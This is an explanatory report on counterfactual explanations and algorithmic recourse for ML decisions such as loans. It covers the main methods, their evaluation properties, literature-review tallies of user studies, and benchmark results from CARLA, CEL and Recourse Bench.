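# Are Counterfactual Explanations Practical? Benchmark Results and Deployed Use

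## What a counterfactual explanation is and what it is meant to do

A counterfactual explanation states the changes to an input that would have led a model to a different, usually better, decision. In the standard example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year and tells her that it would have approved the loan had she earned £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) used this example in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* to propose explanations that would serve the aims of the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, without disclosing the model's inner workings. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, trace the idea to a 2014 paper by Martens and Provost, who explained why a program had labelled a web page as adult by finding the words whose removal would change the label.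 Researchers have since published hundreds of methods for computing such explanations.

The main alternative is a list of features ranked or weighted by their importance to the model's output. Fernández-Loría and colleagues point out that such a list gives a refused applicant little to act on. If she learns that income and loan amount counted most, she still cannot tell whether changing one would be enough, whether she would have to change both, or whether even changing both would fail. They remove this doubt by defining a counterfactual explanation as a set of inputs where changing all of them changes the decision but changing only some of them does not.

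### The closest input with a different decision

Wachter and colleagues look for the changed input that lies nearest to the original. Write x for the person's data, f for the model, y′ for the desired output and d for some measure of distance. The task is then to find the input x′ that

minimises d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′.

"Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box" finds a counterfactual x′ by minimising λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), where f is the model, x the original input, y′ the target output and d a distance. It raises λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′. The model stays fixed and only x′ changes, so the optimisers that train neural networks can run the search. The search can settle on a poor answer, so the method starts it from several random points and keeps the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

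The result then depends almost entirely on d. They suggest adding up the absolute change in each feature, after dividing each change by that feature's median absolute deviation, the typical gap between people's values and the median. The division lets a feature that varies widely across the population change more for the same increase in d. Using absolute instead of squared differences tends to produce answers that change only a few features.

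A small loan model shows how this works. Suppose a lender computes

score = 0.05 × income in $1,000 − 0.04 × card utilisation in % + 0.10 × years in job − 1.2

and approves anyone at 0 or above. Card utilisation is the share of her credit card limits that a person has already borrowed. An applicant with an income of $40,000, utilisation of 60% and two years in her job scores 2.0 − 2.4 + 0.2 − 1.2 = −1.4, and the lender refuses her. Any one of three changes would bring her to exactly 0. To compare them, take the standard deviation of each feature among applicants as the unit of distance; it is a more familiar measure of spread than the median absolute deviation and does the same job.

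| Single change | From | To | Standard deviation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income up by $28,000 | $40,000 | $68,000 | $35,000 | 0.8 |
| Utilisation down by 35 points | 60% | 25% | 25 points | 1.4 |
| 14 more years in the job | 2 years | 16 years | 7 years | 2.0 |

Under this distance, the closest change of any kind is a 70% pay rise. One unit of distance in income adds 1.75 to the score, against 1.0 for utilisation and 0.7 for years in the job, so combining changes would only increase the distance. With squared differences, the closest option combines about $19,000 more income, utilisation about 8 points lower and another year and a half in the job. With no scaling, it is 14 more years with the same employer, purely because 14 is a smaller number than 28 or 35.

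Wachter and colleagues found the same thing with real data. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. Using the same model with each distance measure, they computed what would have to change for each of five students to get an average prediction. Under plain squared distance, some of the answers included impossible grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. Scaling by the standard deviation brought the grade averages back into a normal range. Under their preferred distance, the grade averages stayed the same, and only the exam scores and, for the black students, race changed.

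### From explanation to recourse

Algorithmic recourse is the use of such explanations, or other advice, to help a person reverse an unfavourable decision. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, rewrote the search with that use in mind. They look for an action a, meaning a list of changes to the person's features, that

minimises cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x),

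where +1 is the favourable decision and A(x) is the set of actions open to someone with data x. Age cannot move. A doctorate can be gained and never lost. The number of credit cards has to remain a whole number. Cost replaces distance, and they measure it in percentiles: for an audit of a model, the cost of an action is the largest percentile shift it requires in any one feature, so a cost of 0.25 means that the person must overtake a quarter of the population on something. When they generate advice they use a second version, in which moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income costs more than moving from the 50th to the 55th.

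For linear models like the loan score, their method either finds the easiest action that would change the decision or proves that none exists. Without the proof, a failed search would leave open the possibility that a better search could succeed. In one credit dataset, they found people who had no route to approval, and traced the cause to a feature that recorded whether someone had ever defaulted. Better advice cannot help in such a case, so the model has to change. A lender could, for example, replace the feature with a record of recent defaults.

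In the loan example, a lender might decide that a large pay rise is outside an applicant's control and remove income from A(x). The counterfactual then becomes the 35-point cut in utilisation. If her cards have a combined limit of $10,000, she needs to pay off $3,500. Most people would find that far easier than raising their salary by $28,000, although it is nearly twice as far away under the distance formula.

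Both versions assume that a person can change one feature while the others stay the same, an assumption that Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) dispute in *Algorithmic Recourse*. In their example, a bank lends when salary plus five times the account balance reaches $225,000. An applicant has a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000, so a standard counterfactual would be a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But people in the example save 30% of their salary, which accounts for $22,500 of her balance, and the remaining $2,500 comes from other sources. If her salary rises to $85,000, her balance therefore rises to $28,000, and she qualifies for the loan with a raise $15,000 smaller than the standard counterfactual called for.

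Side effects can also work against the person. Suppose the applicant in the loan example gets her $28,000 rise by moving to a new employer. Her years in the job drop from two to zero, her score comes to −0.2, and the lender refuses her again even though she did what the explanation described. Karimi and colleagues therefore look for the minimal intervention and compute the resulting input from a causal model, a set of equations for how the features affect one another. Somebody has to supply those equations. Wachter and colleagues had considered causal models but decided against them because they thought building an accurate one and conveying it to lay people was extremely hard. Causal models have mostly gone unused in practice since. Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, hold that minimal actions should be the main goal, but concede that researchers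 often solve the distance problem instead because it needs fewer assumptions.

### What makes one counterfactual better than another

Researchers judge counterfactuals by a handful of properties, and the loan example separates them fairly cleanly.

*Validity* means that the changed input receives the desired decision. An income of $68,000 passes, but $65,000 does not. This holds only while the other features stay fixed. Someone with an income of $68,000 and utilisation of 70%, for example, scores −0.4. A stronger guarantee would be that everyone with the stated income gets the loan. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that no method can offer this guarantee, mention only changed values, and return an explanation in every case. Nearly all existing methods offer only the weaker guarantee. Ustun and colleagues acknowledge that a person may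 follow their lists of suggested changes and still fail because she unknowingly altered a feature that the list left out.

*Proximity* is how far the changed input is from the original: 0.8 for the pay rise and 2.0 for the long wait. *Sparsity* is the number of features changed, which is one for each row of the table and three for the spread-out solution. Sparse advice is easier to state but may be harder to follow. For example, a pay rise of $8,000 together with a 25-point cut in utilisation also reaches 0, and some applicants would prefer it to any of the single changes.

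*Plausibility* is whether the changed input looks like a case that could occur. For example, many applicants have spent sixteen years in a job, but a 24-year-old can't have. The survey by Karimi and colleagues distinguishes methods that keep each feature within its permitted range, methods that keep the whole input in a region where the training data are dense, and methods that return a real person from the dataset or someone close to a typical case.

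*Actionability* means that the explanation changes only features that are allowed to change, and only in allowed directions. All three rows of the table pass. *Feasibility* means that this particular person could carry out the change, given its side effects, cost and time. The rows differ on feasibility, since she may be able to pay down the cards but probably can't achieve the 70% rise. An explanation can also be plausible but infeasible. The survey's example is a doctoral student from the Middle East whom the US refuses a visa. Students with similar records and other birthplaces do get visas, so the alternative profile is realistic, but he cannot change his birthplace.

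Some papers use "feasible" for what others call "plausible", and the survey treats actionability and feasibility as one property. Those two are worth distinguishing because a computer can check a list of permitted changes, whereas feasibility depends on facts about a person that the dataset seldom holds. *CEL* (2026), a software library and benchmark for counterfactual methods, illustrates what researchers usually quantify. Its four headings are validity (the share of attempts that reach the target decision), proximity (a distance), sparsity (the fraction of features modified) and plausibility (the likelihood of the changed input under a statistical model of the data). None of these scores reflects whether the person could make the change.

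### What the explanation is for

Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals for three purposes: to help people understand a decision, to give them grounds to contest it, and to show them what to change next time. Later authors added a fourth, helping developers test their models. These purposes require different properties, so a method tuned for one can be useless for another.

Giving advice is the most demanding use of counterfactual explanations. Menis Mastromichalakis, Liartis and Stamou (2025) argue in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* that it requires counterfactuals that are both plausible and actionable, since nobody can act on a suggestion to change their birthplace.

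In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) define contestability as giving a person enough information to demand that the decision-maker revoke a decision already made, and they doubt that counterfactuals do this well. Suppose the lender's file mistakenly shows the applicant's utilisation as 60% when it is 20%. With the correct figure, her score is 0.2 and she should have received the loan. The closest counterfactual mentions only her income, which the file records correctly, so it gives her no hint of the error. Wachter and colleagues had hoped counterfactuals would help people find inaccuracies in their data. A list of all three single changes would at least have shown her the 60% figure. Huang and Grote propose going further and letting people try a limited number of their own changes on the model. If she entered 20%, she would see that the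 model approves her loan.

Restricting the search to actionable changes is a mistake when the goal is to understand how a model behaves. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues describe an engineer who finds that an applicant needs either $10,000 more income, or $1,000 more and a different gender. Comparing the two options reveals a possible bias, but an actionability filter would have removed the second. The race changes in the law school example are also evidence of possible bias. However, as Wachter and colleagues warn, a counterfactual that does not change race does not show that race was irrelevant.

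Counterfactuals also don't need to be plausible when the aim is to find weaknesses, because a security engineer wants to know whether even an empty field or an invalid value changes the decision. This is the same as searching for adversarial examples, which are tiny alterations that make an image classifier mistake one object for another.

### Three levels of evaluation

Ways to test whether an explanation does its job vary widely in effort. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted them into three levels that researchers still use.

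In functionally-grounded evaluation, the researcher computes a formal proxy for quality, such as distance or the number of features changed, without involving human participants. Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with lay people on a simplified task. In one task that Doshi-Velez and Kim list, which suits counterfactuals well, participants see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and have to work out what would change the output to a desired one. Application-grounded evaluation observes the intended users doing the real task. For the loan example, that would mean following refused applicants to see whether they understood the advice, paid down their cards and got the loan.

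Computation alone can measure running time and estimate how closely a suggested input resembles the training data. Testing whether people understand an explanation requires participants, and the only reliable way to find out whether a suggestion was feasible for the people who received it is to see what happens when they try to follow it. Stefanowski (2026) writes in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* that computational evaluation nevertheless dominates research on explainable AI, and that many of the usual criteria for counterfactuals conflict with each other.

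Doshi-Velez and Kim considered computed scores appropriate for immature methods, for cases where experiments on people would be unethical, and especially for kinds of explanation that experiments with people had already validated. In their account, preferring a method because it produces sparser explanations than its rivals requires evidence that sparser explanations are better for the people who read them.

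## What the literature reviews counted and which problems they named

Several literature reviews have counted how often researchers gathered evidence of that kind for counterfactual explanations. These counts show what researchers chose to test and publish. They can't show whether a method works, because a good method may never have been tested and a poor one may have passed a weak test. They also leave out anything a bank or hospital built but never wrote about.

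### How the reviewers chose their papers

Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, collected 39 papers and assessed the algorithms in 29 of them against the same list of properties. The other ten discuss related matters, such as the assumptions behind counterfactuals. Eleven of the 29 algorithms keep their counterfactuals close to the training data, ten take account of which features a person can change, and three respect causal relations between features. Only one can produce counterfactuals for a new person without a new search. None of the 39 papers contained a user study, though Verma and colleagues thought user studies could be considered the gold standard for evaluating advice that people are supposed to act on. Verma, Boonsanong and colleagues (2024) revised the review for *ACM Computing Surveys* as *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic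 Recourses for Machine Learning*.

The survey by Karimi and colleagues, a later version of which appeared in ACM Computing Surveys, has a table of more than 50 technical papers from 2014 to 2020. For each paper, it lists the models, data types and constraints the algorithm supports, whether the paper analyses running time, and whether the code is public. The table has no column for tests with people. Karimi and colleagues warn against using the table to rank methods because the experimental set-ups differ too much.

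Those two collections together covered 52 methods. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, added 48 more, for a total of 100. Their survey also includes 17 papers that propose no method, so it covers 117 papers in all. They published the bibliography with a label on each entry (method, user study, review), so readers can check the classification.

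Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, searched three databases for papers that combine artificial intelligence, explanation, and causes or counterfactuals. After removing duplicates, they had 4,712 records from IEEE Xplore, 709 from Scopus and 124 from Web of Science. They then ran a topic model, which groups documents by the words they share. They kept two of its four groups and read through those by hand, which left 240 documents. The paper gives an initial Scopus count of 116, fewer than the 709 left after they removed duplicates, so one of those figures must be a misprint. The researchers acknowledge that they did not search Google Scholar or follow up the references in the papers they found.

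Guidotti's 2022 review, *Counterfactual explanations and how to find them*, describes how each method works and then runs a selection of them on the same data. Buszydlik's 2024 master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Finding Recourse for Algorithmic Recourse*, reviews 127 publications on recourse and examines how their authors see the problem they are trying to solve.

These reviews overlap heavily, so their agreement counts for less than agreement among independent samples would. Their findings also depend on which papers they collected. Verma and colleagues found no user studies in 39 papers, while Keane and colleagues found 25 in 100. Keane and colleagues give as one example a 2019 method for images by Goyal and colleagues. It appears in the table by Karimi and colleagues but not in the review by Verma and colleagues, where most of the datasets are tables of personal or medical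 data.

### How many methods had a test with people

Later papers usually cite Keane and colleagues for two figures, 21% and 7%. The survey contains several tallies, and they use different denominators.

| What the papers report | Papers | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any user study of counterfactuals | 36 | 117 papers | 31% |
| A user study of a specific method | 25 | 117 papers | 21% |
| The same 25 studies, among method papers only | 25 | 100 methods | 25% |
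| A user study that compares methods with each other | 7 | 100 methods | 7% |
| Any comparison between methods, with or without people | 40 | 100 methods | 40% |
| How often the method gives good or bad explanations | 22 | 100 methods | 22% |

The abstract gives the 21% as a share of the 100 methods, but the body of the paper reports 25 method papers with a user study. The two figures agree only if the 21% is a share of all 117 papers. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Domnich, Välja and colleagues, 2024) cites it as the share of 100 studies that included user evaluations, and *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) has nearly the same wording. On the survey's own figures, the share with any user evaluation is 31%. The corrected figure for methods is 25%, which still means that about three quarters of them were not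 tested with people, so the error makes little difference to the argument.

The 7% figure is similarly ambiguous. Keane and colleagues first use it for the seven papers that compare one method with another in a user study, but in their summary they use it for the share of algorithms whose user studies address the detailed properties of the method. These claims differ because a study could examine a method's properties closely without comparing it to another method. Only the first reading is supported by a count, and the later papers use that one.

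The existing studies were also weaker than the totals suggest. Keane and colleagues criticize them for small samples, poor statistics and designs that nobody could reproduce. Many studies compared counterfactuals with no explanation at all. A positive result there shows that an explanation helps, but not that an elaborate method is better than a simple one. Most results were positive, though some studies found that counterfactuals took more mental effort and did not always do better than other explanations.

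### The five deficits

Keane and colleagues group their criticisms into five deficits. They list neglect of users first because they think it leads to several of the others. Without tests on people, nobody knows which method does better on plausibility, sparsity or coverage.

The next deficit concerns plausibility, which Keane and colleagues define more broadly than this report did earlier. They call an explanation plausible if people find it sensible. They observe that researchers usually declare a method plausible on intuitive grounds, then support the claim by scoring the method on the property it was designed to have, such as closeness to the training data. Being close to the original case doesn't make a counterfactual plausible either. A house with 2.312 rooms is very close to a house with two rooms, but it makes no sense as an explanation.

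Their other example is a recording of electrical activity in the brain. A real recording from the dataset with the other label lies at a distance of 38.29 from the original. A computed counterfactual lies at 3.88, so it scores much better on proximity, but it contains a spike that takes it outside the range of the data. Keane and colleagues think that users would find neither plausible, although this is also the researchers' judgement and was not tested.

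The third deficit is that nobody has settled how sparse an explanation should be. Most researchers agree that fewer changes are better but do not commit to a number. Specific recommendations range from one or two features to between eight and thirty. This gap is probably partly due to differences in the data, since removing ten words from a web page is a much smaller change than altering ten facts about a loan applicant. The early experiments that showed a benefit from counterfactuals changed only one feature at a time, so they could not show how many changes are best. A group at the University of Ulm later found that people preferred two or three changes to one.

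The fourth is coverage, meaning how often a method produces a good explanation across a whole set of cases. An average can hide failures here. If a lender's system gives sensible advice to most applicants and absurd advice to the rest, its mean distance may still look fine. Keane and colleagues argue that even occasional bad explanations could sink a method, because people tend to abandon algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. They cite a study in which up to 36% of some methods' counterfactuals fell outside the range of the data. For a dataset C, they define

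coverage(C) = |{c′ ∈ C : explains(c, c′) for some other c ∈ C}| / |C|,

the fraction of cases that could serve as a good counterfactual for at least one other case. Everything depends on how "explains" is defined. In the original version of this measure, c′ explains c if the two differ in at most two features. This brings back the unsettled question about sparsity. Keane and colleagues accept that the definition needs psychological backing.

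The last deficit is the lack of comparison. The 40% figure overstates how often researchers tested their method against a rival, because it includes papers that compared only variants of their own algorithm. Guidotti similarly reports that papers typically test a new method against the original method by Wachter and colleagues and some variants of the new one. A method can therefore beat every other method in its paper without having been compared with the best alternative.

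To fix this, Keane and colleagues propose four standard scores. *Proximity* uses two common distance measures. *Sparsity* reports how many counterfactuals change one feature, two and so on up to five, instead of the average number of changes. *Coverage* is the share of cases with a good counterfactual, which they provisionally define as one with at most three changes. It is reported with a measure of how many counterfactuals fall outside the data. *Relative distance* divides the average distance of the generated counterfactuals by the average distance between real cases and their nearest real neighbours with a different outcome. A value below 1 means the generated counterfactuals are closer on average than those already in the dataset.

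Researchers could adopt these scores quickly, but the scores rely on distances and feature counts that nobody had checked against human judgement. Keane and colleagues also call for experiments to check them. They leave out two of the four problems that matter most for practical use. They offer no score for whether a suggestion involves only things people can change, because researchers would have to agree on a list of changeable features, and possibly a causal model, for every dataset. They also leave out computing time, along with robustness.

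### How the list of problems grew

The first problem the reviews named was the amount of computation required. In 2019, Artelt and Hammer surveyed ways to compute counterfactuals efficiently for particular kinds of model, such as linear models and decision trees. Verma and colleagues later listed scalability among 15 open research challenges, because nearly all the methods they reviewed had to solve a new optimisation problem for each person.

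Work on feasibility is older than the reviews. In the comparison by Verma and colleagues, the earliest paper to consider which features a person can change dates from 2017. Two groups had refined the idea by separating features that can change from those a person can change directly. A credit score, for instance, changes only as a result of other things, such as income and borrowing. Karimi and colleagues found that the vast majority of the literature still described only the profile that would have received a loan, not the actions that would lead to it.

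Chou and colleagues judged the same gap more harshly. They conclude that counterfactual algorithms designed to work with any model have no basis in a formal theory of causation, and that the main ones therefore yield spurious correlations instead of causes and effects. This is a serious objection to using their output as advice, but it matters less for describing a model. If a lender's model would have approved an applicant with an income of $68,000, that is true of the model regardless of what causes income or repayment.

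The two reviews from 2020 both treated plausibility as a property of data. Verma and colleagues argued that people would struggle to trust a combination of features unlike anything the model had seen. A year later, Keane and colleagues treated plausibility as a question about people. They accepted that an input far from the data is probably a bad explanation, though they wanted experiments to confirm even that. But an input close to the data may still make no sense to the person reading it.

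The reviews were slowest to take up comprehension. Verma and colleagues listed a user study as the thirteenth of their 15 challenges, because computed scores might not capture how easy people think a suggestion is to act on. Keane and colleagues made comprehension the main issue. They also noted that the claim that counterfactual explanations satisfy the GDPR depends on people understanding them.

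Verma and colleagues had already described two robustness problems in 2020. A counterfactual might receive the desired decision only because of a quirk in an overfitted model, or the lender might replace the model before the applicant comes back. Research on robustness later grew enough for Jiang, Leofante and colleagues to write a separate survey, *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, which reports that recent work had exposed severe robustness problems in leading methods.

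Reviewers took longer to identify the lack of agreed standards, since it becomes obvious only when someone compares many methods. Karimi and colleagues attributed the lack of a unifying comparison to trade-offs, because every tool gives up optimal answers, speed, or the ability to return an answer for everyone. Guidotti ran such a comparison and found no method with all the desirable properties. He presented his results as a showcase rather than a ranking, and cautioned that researchers had not agreed on a standard way to evaluate explanations objectively.

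The earlier reviews mostly list properties that a method should have, and their lists keep getting longer. After reviewing the 127 publications, Buszydlik instead objects that researchers have concentrated on producing "actionable" counterfactuals with further desirable properties, such as diversity or robustness, and have left the problem itself "largely uncharted". In a real decision system, the people it affects, experts in the field and the organisation that owns it all influence what happens to a piece of advice.

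The thesis separates three meanings of recourse. The narrowest is the recommendation itself, and a broader one is the whole process by which someone improves their outcome. The broadest also includes building mechanisms that support people through that process, which Buszydlik urges computer scientists to work on. For the loan applicant in the earlier example, recourse in the narrowest sense would be a message telling her to cut her card utilisation to 25%. In the broadest sense, it might also include someone to answer her questions, a way to report that the figure on file is wrong, and an updated message when her circumstances change. Verma and colleagues had suggested part of this in 2020, with an interactive service that applicants could return to at intervals for new instructions.

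Buszydlik also found that public bodies commonly use expert systems, which apply rules written by hand, but that research on recourse has overlooked them. The thesis offers an algorithm for generating recommendations in such systems, and also examines a Dutch city's model for detecting welfare fraud. A master's thesis is limited evidence for a claim about a whole field, but the claim fits the tallies in the older reviews, which list model types, constraints and solvers in great detail and record little about the settings in which anyone would use the results.

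### Whether testing with people has become more common since 2021

Keane and colleagues observed in 2021 that the share of user studies was falling as the number of new methods grew. Researchers have run more user studies since then. Domnich and colleagues list several, with 46 to 500 participants, two of which compared counterfactual methods with each other. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* reports two more experiments, with more than 330 participants in total.

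It is harder to say whether the share has risen, because none of these newer papers repeats the 2021 count on the same basis. The recent tallies cover explainable AI as a whole. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) describes a database search that found 237 papers that seemed to involve human evaluation. Only 54% of them did, or 0.7% of all papers on explainable AI, which implies a total of about 18,000. But the search looked for words such as "user" or "human" just before words such as "experiment", "test" or "evaluation". The second list leaves out "study", so the search could miss a paper whose abstract says only "user study", and the true share is probably higher than 0.7%.

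A survey in *Position* (2026) used a language model to classify explainability papers and found that 11% included user studies. About 17% proposed new metrics, and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation reflects what the model really does. The survey left out human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common, so the 11% applies to machine learning research and not to all work on explanations.

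Neither the 0.7% nor the 11% figure gives the rate of user studies for counterfactual explanations specifically. In the 2026 survey, 31% of the papers dealt with explanations based on concepts inside a model and 19% with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a network's internal computations. Many of these papers don't involve a person affected by a decision, so a low rate of user studies is less surprising there than in work that promises people advice. The difference between the two figures also doesn't show progress from 2025 to 2026, because one comes from a keyword search across a huge database and the other from a classification of papers in chosen venues.

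The newer literature does support the narrower claim that computed scores still dominate comparisons between counterfactual methods. Domnich and colleagues write that researchers rarely use user studies for benchmarking, and *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) says that researchers have rarely checked the standard metrics against human judgements. *Explanation User Interfaces*, a review by Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues (2025), cites several studies which found that most work on explainable AI relies on researchers' intuition about what makes a good explanation.

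The reasons are partly practical. Domnich and colleagues write that recruiting enough qualified people is expensive and that different groups of users can disagree about what counts as a reasonable explanation. A lender would therefore learn only a limited amount from a study of students rating hypothetical loans. A computed benchmark costs much less, and anyone with the code can rerun it on the next method.

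## What benchmarks measure and what they have found

In a benchmark, researchers run several methods on the same data and compare their computed scores. In 2026, one team tested 27 methods on a single laptop.

### How a benchmark runs

The researcher starts with a table of past cases whose outcomes are known, such as borrowers who did or did not repay. She trains a model on most of the rows and uses it to make predictions for the rest. The rows with an unfavourable prediction stand in for rejected applicants. She gives each method the same model and the same rejected rows, and the method tries to change each row so that the model's prediction becomes favourable. She then scores the changed rows and averages the scores for each method.

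*CEL* does this five times, holding out a different fifth of the data each time. In each round it also refits the statistical model of the data that it uses to score plausibility.

A validity of 1 means that the model accepts every changed row. But whether the people would then repay depends on how good the model is. Guidotti trained a random forest and a neural network on HELOC, a dataset of home equity credit applications, and they predicted the outcome correctly 68% and 67% of the time. Always guessing the larger class would have been correct about 52% of the time. A method can have perfect validity on a model like this and still give advice that has little to do with creditworthiness.

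### The datasets

Four datasets come up again and again.

| Dataset | Who the rows describe | Rows | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | People in the 1994 US census | 48,842 | Income above $50,000 |
| German Credit | Borrowers | 1,000 | Good or bad credit risk |
| HELOC | Applicants for home equity credit | 10,459 | Repayment |
| Give Me Some Credit | Borrowers | 150,000 | Serious financial trouble within two years |

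A fifth, COMPAS, covers criminal defendants and whether they reoffended. All of these datasets record each person once, and nobody in them received a counterfactual explanation. They therefore contain no record of whether anyone acted on advice, how long it took, what else changed in the meantime, or whether a second application succeeded. Adult doesn't contain a decision, so a counterfactual on it describes how someone would have to differ for a model to predict that the census had recorded a high income.

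Researchers have to fill these gaps themselves. For example, the datasets do not mark which features a person can change, so Guidotti used common sense and the column names to decide. It is harder to guess how changing one feature would affect others, and benchmarks mostly leave these effects out. *CARLA* (Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues, 2021) excluded causal methods because they usually need the true causal graph. Guidotti defined no score for causality because he knew of no published way to measure it.

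### The first shared comparisons

Pawelczyk and colleagues used the software library CARLA to compare 11 methods on three datasets: Adult, COMPAS and Give Me Some Credit. For each dataset, they explained a logistic regression and a small neural network. No method was best overall. DiCE, which looks for a varied set of counterfactuals, and the method by Ustun and colleagues changed the fewest features. CEM made the smallest total change, and random sampling in growing spheres around the person was fastest.

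Pawelczyk and colleagues tested the method by Ustun and colleagues on a neural network by approximating the network with a linear model around each person. The resulting advice worked for 28% of rejected people on Adult and 7% on Give Me Some Credit. Even on logistic regression, the kind of model the method was designed for, the advice worked for only 52% and 39%. Some of the people for whom it failed may have had no permitted route to approval. The original method can prove when no route exists, but the success rate does not separate these people from those who had a route that the search missed.

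Pawelczyk and colleagues also counted how often each method changed features that should have stayed fixed, which on the Adult dataset were age, sex and race. Five of the methods use a model of the data, or real people from it, to keep their counterfactuals realistic. On average, each of these five changed more than one of the three fixed features. A method that moves someone towards a typical high earner will tend to change their demographics too, unless it is prevented from doing so.

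Guidotti's comparison used four datasets and covered more of the simple approaches, including picking the nearest real person with a different outcome. Its most useful part for judging practical use is one worked example from German Credit. A 24-year-old skilled employee who rents his home wants to borrow 3,271 marks over 20 months for domestic appliances. A neural network rejects his application, and Guidotti requested three counterfactuals from each method.

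Three methods found no counterfactual for the loan applicant under any of the several settings tried: CEM, CEGP (which steers the search towards typical members of the other class) and the method by Wachter and colleagues. The CEML toolbox returned one suggestion, to have no telephone. Brute-force search gave the same suggestion twice and then proposed a co-applicant. The nearest-neighbour method suggested spreading the loan over 33 or 57 months. DiCE changed at least five features in each suggestion and always set the applicant's age to 35.5. One of its suggestions also changed his sex and made the loan's purpose a holiday.

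One applicant and one model aren't enough to rank the methods, but this example shows that the scores can miss whether advice is reasonable. "No telephone" is valid, changes a single feature, and passes the actionability check because Guidotti had not listed the telephone as fixed. It would do well on nearly every score, yet no sensible loan officer would suggest it. The co-applicant suggestion does equally well on those scores and is reasonable.

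### CEL: 14 methods on 18 datasets

CEL is meant to remove the differences in data splits, models and scores that make separate studies hard to compare. Its 18 datasets range in size from 178 wines to 93,888 loans from the platform Lending Club. Thirteen of the tasks are to predict a category and five are to predict a number. Only some involve decisions about people. Others involve handwritten digits, the strength of concrete and the resistance of yacht hulls.

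Ten of the 14 methods are local, meaning they compute an explanation for each case separately. Two are global and search for one change, or one direction of change, that would work for everybody. The other two are group-wise and search for one that would work for each subgroup.

Most of the local methods reached perfect validity across the datasets in the main results. The exceptions were CADEX, which did only moderately well on data that mix numbers and categories, and a method by Artelt and Hammer whose results varied widely. The other scores pulled in different directions:

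| Score | Local methods that did well | What they gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | CADEX, Wachter | Their answers may lie where data are rare |
| Sparsity | DiCE, CEGP | DiCE's answers were less typical of the data; CEGP was the slowest |
| Plausibility | PPCEF, CCHVAE | They changed more features than DiCE |

One of these results comes partly from an overlap between the method and the metric. PPCEF searches for inputs that are likely under a normalizing flow, a kind of neural network that estimates how common an input is. CEL also uses a normalizing flow to score plausibility, and two researchers worked on both CEL and PPCEF. Keane and colleagues criticised this practice of scoring a method on the property it was designed to have. Stefanowski, another of PPCEF's developers, describes the same pattern across the field.

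Among the global methods, GLOBE-CE and GLANCE came close to perfect validity, while AReS reached only 0.17 on Adult, so its advice worked for about one rejected person in six. AReS looks for a single fixed change for everyone, whereas the other two give people a shared direction and let the size of the change vary. In the loan example, telling everyone to cut their utilisation by 10 points would help only applicants who had just missed the threshold, but telling them to cut it until they pass would help many more.

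Global methods are meant to show developers and auditors how a model treats a whole population, so the low score for AReS matters less for individual advice than for auditing, where a rule that fails for five people in six gives a poor picture of the model. Splitting people into several groups helped GLANCE match the validity of the local methods, although its answers were in sparser parts of the data. The other group-wise method, T-CREx, rarely succeeded, but when it did, its answers were closer and more plausible.

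### Recourse Bench: 27 methods and their published claims

CEL's main results average over logistic regression and small neural networks, so it is hard to spot a method that works on one and fails on the other. *Recourse Bench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) reports the two separately. It tests 27 methods on Adult, COMPAS, a dataset of Boston house prices and a credit dataset. The paper cites Give Me Some Credit as the source of the credit data, but the data has a column for sex, which Give Me Some Credit lacks, so it is probably a different dataset. For each combination, the benchmark samples at most 50 rejected cases.

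The methods ran on four kinds of model, but two of the four were each used by only one method. The other 25 methods ran on a linear model, a neural network with two hidden layers, or both. The table gives the validity of seven of these 25 methods, with the linear model first and the neural network second.

| Method | COMPAS | Credit | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 1.00 → 0.74 | 1.00 → 0.70 | 0.68 → 0.44 |
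| REVISE | 1.00 → 0.70 | 0.94 → 0.58 | 0.80 → 0.36 |
| PROBE | 1.00 → 0.68 | 1.00 → 0.50 | 1.00 → 0.26 |
| LARR | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.78 | 1.00 → 0.72 |
| CFVAE | 1.00 → 0.38 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| DiCE | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Growing Spheres | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |

Seven of the 25 methods had perfect validity with both models on all four datasets. Others lost a quarter or more of their successes when a neural network, tiny by current standards, replaced the linear model. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that many methods rely on the model being roughly linear around each person, or struggle to search when it isn't. On COMPAS, however, the validity of a method called Gravitational rose from 0.10 to 0.80. Ahmed and colleagues kept the settings from each original paper or its code, so tuning might recover some of the losses.

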